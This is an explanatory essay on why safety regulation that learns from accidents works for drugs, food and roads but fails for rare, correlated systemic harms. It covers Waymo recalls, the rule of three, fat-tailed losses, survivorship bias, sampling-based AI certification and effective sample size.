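# Why safety regulation driven by accidents fails for correlated systemic harms, and what can supplement it

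## How food, drug and road regulation learns from accidents

Incident-driven regulation means making and revising safety rules mainly in response to recorded accidents. A regulator collects reports of harm, looks for a cause, changes a rule or orders a recall, and checks whether the harm becomes rarer. Much of the safety law for medicines, meat and cars came about this way, and the method has a good record with all three. It does much worse with financial crises and other hazards in which one cause can hurt a large part of a society at once, mostly because the harms themselves are different.

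An incident is an event in which harm occurs, such as a crash that injures someone. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, doses taken or years of operation. Harms are correlated when they tend to occur together, because they share a cause or one sets off the next. If ten thousand depositors lose their savings in the same week, their losses are correlated, whereas two car crashes on the same day in Ohio and Oregon are almost certainly independent. Systemic harm disables a system that much of society depends on, such as payments or the power supply, so the damage exceeds the sum of the separate losses.

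### The learning loop

Regulators of food, drugs and roads all go round roughly the same circuit:

1. Somebody gets hurt.
2. A doctor, a police officer, a manufacturer or the injured person reports it.
3. Analysts divide the number of reports by exposure, which turns a count into a rate.
4. Investigators trace the harm to a cause, such as a bad batch, a weak component or a line of software.
5. The regulator writes a rule, or the manufacturer recalls the product.
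6. Analysts count again to see whether the rate fell.

Dividing by exposure matters because activity grows. If a bus company doubles its mileage and has 50% more crashes, its buses have become safer per mile, but looking only at the raw count would make them seem more dangerous. The second count matters because fixes often fail, and regulators won't find out unless they check.

### Drugs

In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company began to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial medicine, as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical relative of antifreeze. Nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity, and *Elixirs, diluents*, a history, explains that the law at the time required no such test before sale. The elixir killed 105 patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists, who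 recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons made, so fewer than six gallons had caused the deaths. The FDA could seize the elixir only because it was technically misbranded, since the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none.

According to the FDA's history, a bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law had by then been stuck in Congress for five years. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, adds that the bill had stalled even though legislators had settled most of their disagreements by 1937. The deaths got the bill moving and changed its content. The Act that President Franklin Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938 required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

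Thalidomide prompted the next change in drug law. The West German firm Grünenthal began selling this sedative in 1957, and many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. It malformed the limbs and organs of some 10,000 children worldwide before doctors in Germany and Australia made the connection in 1961. The usual count for the United States is 17. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had repeatedly returned applications to sell the drug there and asked for better safety data. The 1938 Act, which Congress passed after an earlier disaster, gave her the power to do this and so spared the country most of the harm. In October 1962 Congress tightened the law again, requiring manufacturers to prove with well-controlled trials that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

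Drug regulation is precautionary, but it developed partly in response to accidents, so classing it as simply "reactive", as people sometimes do, is a mistake. A new medicine normally goes through laboratory tests, animal tests and several phases of human trials before anyone may sell it, so a good deal of the learning happens on a few thousand volunteers who know they are in an experiment. Legislators demanded proof of safety after the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings and proof of effect after thalidomide.

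Accident reports still have work to do after approval, because a trial of a few thousand people will usually miss a harm that strikes one patient in 10,000. Doctors and patients may report suspected side effects to the FDA, and manufacturers must pass on serious, unexpected ones within 15 days. The weak point is exposure. The FDA's database holds reports of harm, with no matching count of the people who took the drug and felt fine, and nobody knows what share of the harms reaches it. Analysts cannot compute a rate from that. A common workaround, the proportional reporting ratio, compares shares of reports instead:

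$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here $a$ is the number of reports about the drug that mention a given reaction, and $b$ is the number that do not; $c$ and $d$ are the same counts for all other drugs. If 5% of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, against 1% for the rest, the ratio is 5. A high ratio is only a reason to investigate, because news coverage can raise it with no change in the drug.

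### Food

In January 1993 a doctor in Seattle noticed an unusual number of children with a kidney disease that can follow bloody diarrhoea, and told the state health department. Within about a week, investigators compared what sick and healthy people had eaten and concluded that the source was hamburgers from the fast-food chain Jack in the Box. The meat carried *E. coli* O157:H7, a dangerous strain of a common gut bacterium, and the restaurants had not cooked it hot enough to kill it. More than 700 people in four western states fell ill and four children died.

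Washington caught the outbreak partly because it already required doctors to report this infection. People in Las Vegas were also falling ill from the same chain's hamburgers, but health officials there did not recognise an outbreak until Washington announced its own. Local laboratories did not routinely test for the strain.

New rules followed quickly. In 1994 the Department of Agriculture declared the strain an adulterant in raw ground beef, which made it illegal to sell beef contaminated with it. In 1996 the department required meat plants to find and control the points where contamination could enter. That year the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also set up PulseNet, a network of laboratories that compare the DNA of bacteria from patients in different places. For example, two cases in Ohio and three in Texas might seem isolated to officials in each state. If the bacteria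 match, all five patients probably ate food from one source, and investigators can start asking them about foods such as lettuce or beef.

Better tracing links scattered illnesses into recognised outbreaks, so the recorded number of outbreaks can rise while food becomes safer. Anyone who uses this number to judge food safety rules has to check whether illness changed or only how well outbreaks are detected.

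### Roads

Road safety has the best data of the three fields. When President Lyndon Johnson signed two safety laws on 9 September 1966, he told his guests that traffic had killed nearly three times as many Americans in that century as all the country's wars (Weingroff, 2021, *A Moment in Time*). The laws brought federal safety standards for new vehicles and, soon after, a recall system for defective ones.

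The standard measure of road safety is deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Deaths are counted more reliably than injuries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Highway Traffic Safety Policies* (2016), because investigators look into nearly every fatal crash, whereas local agencies report injuries unevenly and the national injury totals are estimates from samples. CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety* puts the death rate at 18 in 1925 and 1.7 in 1997. It was about 5.5 in 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which writes the vehicle standards, estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2026). Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (2026) reports a further fall to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, when Americans drove 0.8% further than a year before and road deaths fell 2.5%.

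The trend alone cannot show how much of the fall in the death rate was due to the 1966 law. The rate fell by a little under 3% a year both from 1925 to 1966 and from 1966 to 2025. The early gains from better roads and more practised drivers may have been running out, and the law's federal vehicle standards may have kept the decline going, but the trend cannot show what would have happened without them.

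NHTSA has tried to estimate how many deaths its vehicle safety standards have prevented, feature by feature, from seat belts to electronic stability control. Its *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* puts the total at more than 860,000 between 1968 and 2019. About 40,000 of those were in 2019 alone, slightly more than the number of people who died on the roads that year. The total may be too high, because the agency is evaluating its own rules and carmakers would surely have fitted some of these features without them, but even half of it would be more than 430,000 deaths prevented.

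### A current case: Waymo's robotaxis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By its own analysis, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, those rates amount to about 180 injury crashes for Waymo and a little over 1,000 for human drivers.

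To compare its cars fairly with human drivers, Waymo adjusts the human crash rate. It raises the rate because human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These choices affect the result, and Waymo is assessing its own cars, though it publishes the data and other people can repeat the calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, did its own analysis of an earlier period. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Its agreement with Waymo's analysis is reassuring. The institute also points out that companies must report crashes but need not report miles. Waymo volunteers its mileage but its competitors do not, so nobody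 outside those firms can calculate how often their cars crash per mile.

An average this good doesn't rule out specific faults, which Waymo and NHTSA deal with through recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, documents one such recall almost day by day. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a side effect, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car would drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The first known case came on 22 September. Engineers noticed a rise in such events in October and found the cause. By 17 November, every affected car had new software, a fast response at eight weeks from the first known case. Police or other authorities had issued 12 citations by then, and no car had hit anyone.

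In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had worked, because most of the school-bus violations had happened after Waymo finished installing it, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is separately looking for the cause of repeated events in Austin.

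Waymo's cars also kept driving into closed freeway lanes after a recall. In April 2026 six cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving, began to update its software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven more closed-lane events between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide, and a new recall covered what appears to be the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo was still working on the remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual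 Traffic Control* (2026). The 82% figure is of little use in judging this problem because its human benchmark excludes freeways.

This looks more like trial and error working as its defenders say it does than like a regulatory failure. The company made several attempts at a hard problem and learned each time that it had not solved it, and the failures alarmed some road crews but caused no reported injuries. These closed-lane events were strictly near misses, so a regulator who waited for incidents would have had nothing to act on. The case for learning from mistakes is strong wherever they do this little harm.

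### Whether organisations learn from failure

The loop depends on people changing what they do after a failure, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Researchers who study archival records mostly find that they do. Madsen and Desai found in 2010 that satellite launches became more likely to succeed as an organisation's past failures accumulated, and others have published related findings for railways and airlines. Researchers who do fieldwork mostly find the opposite. Tucker and Edmondson watched hospital nurses in the early 2000s and concluded that hospitals were not learning from the daily problems their staff ran into. Edmondson later asked executives what share of failures in their organisations truly deserved blame. They estimated perhaps 2% to 5%, but said their organisations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. The loop stops when staff don't report failures because they expect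 blame.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, which reviews both bodies of work, suggests that the split arises partly because the usual statistical method finds learning even where there is none. The method tests whether the chance of failure falls as past failures accumulate, with past successes held constant. But a hospital's record after its third failure, up to and including its fourth, is by construction a run of successes that ends in a failure, so failure seems to become likelier as successes accumulate. Nearly every stretch between failures has this shape, however good or bad the hospital, so the regression makes past successes look harmful and past failures look instructive. The usual significance tests are also unreliable when the inputs are running totals. In 1,000 sets of random data with a constant 1% failure rate, the method correctly found no effect less than 1% of the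 time.

The paper then examines nearly 112,000 liver transplants performed in the United States from 1989 to 2011. The usual method finds "learning" in these records, but only about half as much as it finds in random numbers. A sounder test is whether a patient's death within a day of surgery makes the next operation at the same centre safer. It did not, and the next patient's risk was, if anything, slightly higher.

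This is decent evidence that a single hospital does not learn quickly from its own last failure. It is much weaker evidence against learning through regulation, and the paper does not claim that no learning happens. About 1% of operations were followed by death within a day, so the average centre had around eight such deaths in two decades, too few to learn much from when their causes differ. A national registry or crash database pools thousands of cases, outsiders analyse them, and the resulting rule binds organisations that never had the accident. If organisations are poor at learning from failure on their own, that is a reason to value compulsory reporting and independent investigators.

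### What the loop relies on

A regulator who waits for harm before acting can limit exposure only if the harm appears quickly. The 1993 hamburgers made people ill within days, while some of the meat was still in restaurant freezers. By contrast, diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women from the 1940s, caused a rare cancer in some of their daughters years later. Doctors linked the cancer to the drug only in 1971, when the daughters were in their teens and twenties. By then millions of women had taken it.

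The harm also has to be traceable to its cause. Thalidomide caused malformations so unusual that two doctors on different continents could both suspect the same drug. If it had instead raised the rate of heart disease by 10%, the same number of victims might have gone unnoticed among the other cases.

Learning from accidents requires many harms that are largely independent. About 100 people a day still die on American roads, mostly in unconnected crashes, so a change in the rate stands out within a year or so and each crash adds some information. Regulators learn less from harms that share a cause. Waymo's school-bus recall covered 3,067 cars, and the company estimated that 100% of them had the defect, because they all ran the same software. The 12 citations all involved that one defect, so they revealed much less about what else might be wrong with the fleet than 12 unrelated faults would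 have.

Finally, each harm has to be small compared with the society that learns from it. The elixir killed 105 people, but the FDA and the newspapers could still do their work, and Congress passed a law eight months later. The loop works only if someone can still count the losses and change the rules, and if the country can bear the losses from the first few rounds.

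## Checking whether past incidents can reveal the risk

Before relying on accident reports, a regulator should work out whether they could reveal a dangerous risk in time to act. This takes a few lines of arithmetic, and for many hazards the answer is plainly yes. The difficult cases are hazards with few accidents or none. A dam that has stood for 30 years would have the same accident record whether it was very safe or was dangerous and had survived by chance.

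### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has done 100 operations of a new kind and no patient has died. Let $p$ be the chance of a death in one operation, and assume that this chance is the same every time and that the operations are independent. The chance of $n$ operations in a row without a death is then $(1-p)^n$. The next step is to find the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

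$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For the surgeon, this comes to 3%. If the true death rate were any higher, the chance of 100 operations without a death would be less than 5%, so statisticians call 3% the 95% upper bound. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to their fellow surgeons, many of whom were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. The rule works well for $n$ above 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

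The surgeon's true death rate may be far below this upper bound, since a hundred operations are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 2%.

### Two hazards with the same expected deaths

Hazard A kills 100 people a year in separate accidents. Hazard B has a 1% chance each year of a single event that kills 10,000 people. Both kill 100 people a year on average, so a simple cost-benefit analysis would treat them alike.

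If Hazard A becomes 50% more dangerous, its annual deaths rise from about 100 to about 150. Counts of independent accidents vary from year to year with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the average, which is 10 for an average of 100. A count of 150 is five standard deviations above that average, and would occur by chance about twice in a million years. The regulator would suspect a change within a few months and be sure within a year.

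Hazard B has a $0.99^{30}$, or 74%, chance of causing no event in 30 years. After 30 quiet years, the upper bound on its yearly probability is still 3/30, or about 10%. At 10% a year it would kill 1,000 people a year on average, so the record is compatible with a hazard ten times as deadly as Hazard A. It would take about 300 quiet years to bring the bound down to 1%.

Incident records are unlikely to reveal a 50% rise in Hazard B, from 1% to 1.5% a year. The chance of 30 years without an event is 74% before the rise and 64% after it, so a quiet 30 years is weak evidence either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at 95% confidence, the regulator would need roughly 3,000 years of records. Even after a disaster had killed 10,000 people, the regulator would know little about the rate. One event in 30 years gives an estimate of about 3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from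 below 0.1% to 17%.

Smoking kills 400,000 Americans a year, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, don't class this as a catastrophe because the total comes from many isolated risks. In their view, a natural disaster that killed as many people would be a monumental catastrophe. They add that society has little or no experience with any particular kind of catastrophe because each kind is rare.

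The upper bound is easy to misuse. A regulator who put 10% into a cost-benefit calculation for Hazard B would budget for 1,000 deaths a year and might overspend badly. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a deliberately cautious figure can distort later decisions, and recommends combining the incident record with everything else analysts know. Assuming no other knowledge doesn't settle the estimate, because two standard ways of expressing ignorance in numbers give different results. From the same 30 years without an incident, the uniform prior gives an estimate of 3.1% a year and the Jeffreys prior gives 1.6%.

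*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding upper bounds for several hazards also compounds the caution in each one. If ten separate hazards have each gone 30 years without an event, each has an upper bound of 10% a year, and the ten bounds add up to 100%. But treating the same 30 years as a single record with no events of any kind gives an upper bound of 10% a year for all ten together.

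Both criticisms are correct, and both are reasons to look for evidence outside the accident record, such as engineering tests or the behaviour of similar systems. The rule of three measures what the record alone can establish, which is very little for Hazard B.

### Test-driving driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applies the rule of three to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which is how far a driverless fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

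That is the best case, since real cars will eventually be in a fatal crash. To estimate a rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, an analyst needs about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ events. Driverless cars as safe as human drivers would travel 8.8 billion miles before 96 deaths occurred. Hazard A produces 96 deaths in just under a year, whereas Hazard B would take 9,600 years to produce 96 events, which would kill 960,000 people.

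| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller differences in safety take far more miles to detect. Showing that the cars cause 5% fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. This has held up, as Waymo built its long driverless record largely by carrying passengers.

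### When minor crashes can stand in for deaths

The table also suggests using less severe incidents to estimate the risk of fatal crashes, since measuring injury and crash rates takes far fewer miles than measuring death rates. Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, argues in a reply to the RAND calculation that a car which is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones. It says that few minor crashes combined with many deaths would be very hard to explain. If so, the minor crashes in a few million miles of driving already provide a good deal of information about how often fatal ones will happen.

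A drop in minor crashes is good evidence of a drop in deaths when minor and fatal crashes have the same causes, such as late braking or failing to see a pedestrian. The ratio of minor crashes to deaths must also stay roughly the same. American drivers have about 70 reported injuries for every death. Suppose a driverless fleet has 80% fewer injuries per mile than human drivers. If the human ratio applies, it also has 80% fewer deaths per mile. But if its injuries are five times as likely to be fatal, it kills as many people per mile as human drivers do.

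A fleet could end up with such a ratio if its cars were excellent in low-speed traffic but sometimes drove into closed freeway lanes. Analysts can partly test for this by comparing the declines in minor, moderate and serious injuries. If all three have fallen by about the same percentage, the death rate has probably fallen too. If serious injuries have fallen much less than minor ones, the minor ones are a poor guide to deaths.

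Some disasters have no minor version. Most large fires at a chemical plant begin as small fires, so a log of small fires is useful evidence about large ones. But that log contains no advance sign of an earthquake that breaks every tank at once. If Hazard B is like the earthquake, counting small events will not shorten the 300 years.

### Losses with fat tails

We have so far assumed that every Hazard B event kills the same number of people. Real disasters vary in size, and for many kinds the losses are fat-tailed, meaning that rare extreme events make up a large share of the total. Before 2005 the costliest American hurricane was Andrew, at $41.5 billion in 2011 dollars. Resources for the Future's *Fat-Tailed Distributions* notes that Katrina then cost $91 billion, more than twice the old record. Human height is not fat-tailed, so the tallest person in the world is never twice as tall as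 the second tallest.

Nuclear accidents are a more extreme case. In the data behind *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), Chernobyl cost about $32 billion and Fukushima about $166 billion. According to *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), Fukushima accounts for about 60% of the damage from all recorded accidents. An average of the losses calculated just before March 2011 would therefore have been only about 40% of one calculated just after.

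The usual model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss larger than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. For nuclear accidents, $\alpha$ is about 0.4, so a loss ten times as large is only $10^{0.4}$, or about 2.5, times as rare, and the largest accidents account for most of the total. When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the model's average is infinite, and the observed average keeps climbing as the record grows longer. Real losses have some ceiling, so the true average is finite, but it can be well above the average of a short record.

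The observed average can be too high or too low. For Hazard B, 74% of possible 30-year records show no deaths, 22% show one event and an average of 333 deaths a year, and the remaining 4% show more than one event. The average across all possible records is the correct 100 deaths a year, but a regulator sees only one record, and in most records the average is too low.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) estimates how much the historical record understates the average death toll of wars. It fits a fat-tailed curve to past death tolls, caps the largest possible toll at the number of people alive, and calculates an average that includes wars larger than any so far. When smaller conflicts are included, this average is almost three times the historical one. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) finds no trend in the time between wars, so a few decades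 without a very large war are poor evidence that the risk has fallen. The factor of three depends on the shape of the curve where there are no data, so it is less certain than the finding that the historical average is too low.

Extrapolating from small losses can also underestimate the risk of large ones. *Multiple Outlier Detection* finds that the largest nuclear accidents were worse than even a fat-tailed curve fitted to the smaller ones would predict. Only about three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, support this finding. If it is right, the worst accidents involve something that the smaller ones do not.

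### When the technology changes

The rule of three assumes that the chance of harm stays the same from the first trial to the last. Suppose the industry behind Hazard B has been quiet for 30 years but replaced its control systems five years ago. If the new systems could fail in new ways, only the last five years count, and the upper bound rises from about 10% a year to 45%. (With so few trials 3/n is too crude, so this figure comes from solving $(1-p)^5 = 0.05$ directly.)

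Discarding all records from before a system changed is often too strict. A dam with new gates still stands on the same rock, so its older record remains good evidence about the foundations. Using that record requires an engineering argument about which of the old failure modes are still present and which new ones the change could have introduced.

Frequent software updates make this worse, because a fleet that gets new software every few weeks may never drive 275 million miles on one version. Driverless Future argues that the failure rate should fall with each accident, since a developer can correct a fault in every car at once or ground the whole fleet. That is largely true, but an update can also introduce a fault in every car at once, as Waymo found with school buses.

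Human drivers' death rate has also been falling, so the standard of comparison keeps changing. For these reasons, Kalra and Paddock recommended rules designed from the start to be revised, with pilot studies to produce new evidence and scheduled reviews to act on it. Such rules suit driverless cars because failures in a pilot study can be small. For a hazard like B, a pilot study lasting a few years will almost certainly pass without an incident.

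### Records that only survivors can keep

If a study recruits ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, none of them will have had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because anyone who had died of a heart attack could not be in the group. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, contrasts this with a study that picks ten young people on the diet at random and finds that all of them reach 100, which would be strong evidence for the diet. Regulators also see only survivors when, for example, they estimate banking losses from the books of banks still in business.

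Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody is left to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that catastrophes that could cause extinction therefore look rarer in historical records than they really are. In the paper's example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the 500 that did. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still had people, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past, although the true chance is 5.5 times as high.

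The bias is larger for deadlier events, and it has no limit for events that nobody could survive. It matters most where estimates come from Earth's own geological record. Evidence from elsewhere, such as telescope surveys of asteroids, reduces it. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the ages of planets to estimate that planet-destroying events happen less than once in a billion years.

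Thomas thinks the correction is a mistake. He imagines a man who flips a coin many times to learn how often it lands heads, with a dog beside him that sometimes barks at heads. The dog never barks, which is evidence that there were few heads, but once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. Similarly, once geologists have counted the eruptions, they learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from the fact that none was fatal. The factor of 5.5 is correct for someone who knows the true chance and wants to predict what survivors will find. Someone estimating the true chance from what survivors find must also consider that long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

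The dispute is about whether ordinary reasoning about chance still applies when the outcome determines how many people exist to reason about it. Thomas says it does, and his argument is stronger, at least for someone estimating a rate from a long record.

The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. By the rule of three, this implies an upper bound on natural extinction of about 1 in 67,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, reach similar figures: almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. When they tried to correct for survivorship, the bounds moved by less than a factor of two in their simplest model. The bounds failed only under an assumption they consider implausible, that humans always need a fixed time, nearly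 as long as the whole record, to become capable of science.

They state explicitly that no such guarantee covers hazards our ancestors never faced. Rival states have held nuclear weapons for almost 80 years without a nuclear war, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4% on the yearly probability of one. For any hazard that could cause human extinction, new or old, the number of past extinctions is always zero, so a regulator who waits for one will never act.

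### Certifying AI systems by sampling

When accidents are too rare or too harmful to wait for, a regulator can try to get data from tests instead. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes this for AI systems. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. A tester then samples the system's behaviour in those conditions and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if the bound is no higher than the limit.

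The worked example is the camera system of a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The tester takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many random variations of it by adding glare, lens scratches or sensor noise. For each variation, the tester records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the curve gives the probability that the system will choose a wrong answer. The tester repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

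The proposal would force the authority to say publicly how much failure it accepts. Anyone with access to the system could repeat the test without seeing the system's inner workings. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where researchers could also calculate the exact answer, the method came within 1% of it.

Very small failure probabilities are hard to verify by testing. Levy and Perl take their limit of one failure in a billion hours from aviation. Their margin for error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent samples is likely to lie from the truth. Reducing this margin to one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images, or 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. A tester who counted failures directly and found none would need far fewer images, but 4.6 billion is still an enormous test.

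The tester can estimate a tiny probability for each image from a modest number of variations, but only by assuming that the bell curve holds in the tail, where nobody has sampled. Fat-tailed losses show why that assumption is risky. The paper acknowledges that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic fault, leading testers to certify an unsafe system. It also reports that the scores often do not follow a bell curve when testers add typing errors to the input of language models. In one such test, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true failure rate, but that rate was around 6%, so the result is weak evidence that the method would be accurate for a rate of one in a billion.

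The test samples are independent because the tester draws them at random, but failures in use may be correlated. For example, a million copies of a system might each make one decision a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. If the copies fail independently, there is about one failure a day, and the regulator faces something like Hazard A. If the failures come from a rare input that reaches every copy on the same day, there may be none for 2,700 years on average and then a million at once. A certificate for the average failure rate would be equally valid in both cases.

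The certificate also lapses when conditions move outside the agreed range or the developer makes an important change, and it doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Within those limits, sampling is a sensible way to control frequent, separate failures before release, but it cannot by itself rule out a rare failure that many copies share.

### A checklist

Hazard A passes all of these checks, but Hazard B fails the first two whatever its causes. When a hazard fails this early, the regulator needs evidence other than past incidents before deciding how safe it is.

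| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| If no harm has occurred, divide 3 by the number of trials. | The result is higher than the risk society would accept. |
| Calculate how long a 50% rise in the risk would take to show. | It would take decades, or it would take several disasters. |
| If minor events stand in for serious ones, compare their causes and measure the ratio between them. | Serious events have causes that minor ones lack, or the ratio comes from a different technology. |
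| Remove the largest loss and recalculate the average. | The average falls by a third or more. |
| Count only the exposure since the last important change. | Too little remains to give a useful bound. |
| Find out how cases entered the record. | The worst-hit cases dropped out, or nobody would survive to report one. |
| Look for a single fault or shock that could affect many trials at once. | The trials share software, a supplier, a location or a source of funding. |

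## Finding what would make many failures happen together

If 10,000 machines run the same program for a year without crashing, they do not provide 10,000 independent trials, because one bug could crash them all. Before trusting a large safety record, a regulator has to work out how many separate trials it contains and what could make the units fail together.

### Effective sample size

Effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. Suppose there are $n$ units and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Then

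$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Statisticians use this formula when they study people in groups. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the example of classes of 20 students with a correlation of 0.05 between classmates. The denominator is then 1.95, so 400 students in 20 classes carry about as much information as 205 independent students. Doubling the number of classes raises that to 410, while doubling the size of each class adds just as many students but raises it only to 271.

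The users of a single product are like one large class. If $\rho$ is 0.01, a million users carry about as much information as 100 independent ones, and so do ten million, because the effective sample size levels off at $1/\rho$ for large $n$. A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice by comparing two users.

The value of $\rho$ depends on the kind of failure. A fleet of cars might have a $\rho$ near 0 for burst tyres and near 1 for a software fault, so its record could be excellent evidence about tyres but poor evidence about software.

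### One bad year in fifty

Suppose 100 units, such as dams, banks or servers, each have an average 1% chance of failing in a year. If they fail independently, ten or more will fail in the same year less than once in ten million years.

Now suppose that one year in fifty brings a shock in which each unit fails with probability 40%. To keep the average at 1%, the probability in the other years has to be

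$$\frac{0.01 - 0.02\times 0.40}{0.98} \approx 0.2\%$$

| | Independent units | Units with a shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 37% | 80% |
| Ten or more failures in one year | Once in 13 million years | Once in 50 years |

In 49 years out of 50, the units with the shared shock look five times safer than they are. A 30-year record has a 55% chance of containing no shock. Such a record would show about six failures in 3,000 unit-years. From it, an analyst who assumed that units fail independently would estimate a failure rate of 0.2% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07% to 0.44%, well below the true rate of 1%.

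The correlation between any two units in this example is about 0.31, which makes the 100 units equivalent to about three independent ones. But the analyst cannot measure that correlation from the 30 quiet years, because the units fail independently in those years. All of the correlation comes from the difference between ordinary years and shock years. To find it before a shock, the analyst has to look at how the units are built, where they are, how they are connected and what their owners would do in trouble.

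### Four mechanisms and the data that expose them

Many units contain the same part, program or gene, so a flaw in that component affects all of them. An inventory of the units' components will reveal this if it extends to the suppliers' suppliers. For example, two firms may buy from different software companies that both rent servers from the same data centre. Engineers can usefully summarise the overlap as the chance that two units picked at random both have the component. If 90% of units have it, that chance is 81%. To find out whether the component is a weakness, engineers can expose two units that differ only in that component to the same stress.

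A single outside shock can make many units fail together. An earthquake, for example, can break every tank at a chemical plant even if each came from a different maker. An inventory of parts would make the plant look safer than it is. The regulator needs a map of where the units are and a history of that kind of shock, which often goes back much further than the history of the industry. A river may have a century of flood records even if the power station beside it has operated for only ten years.

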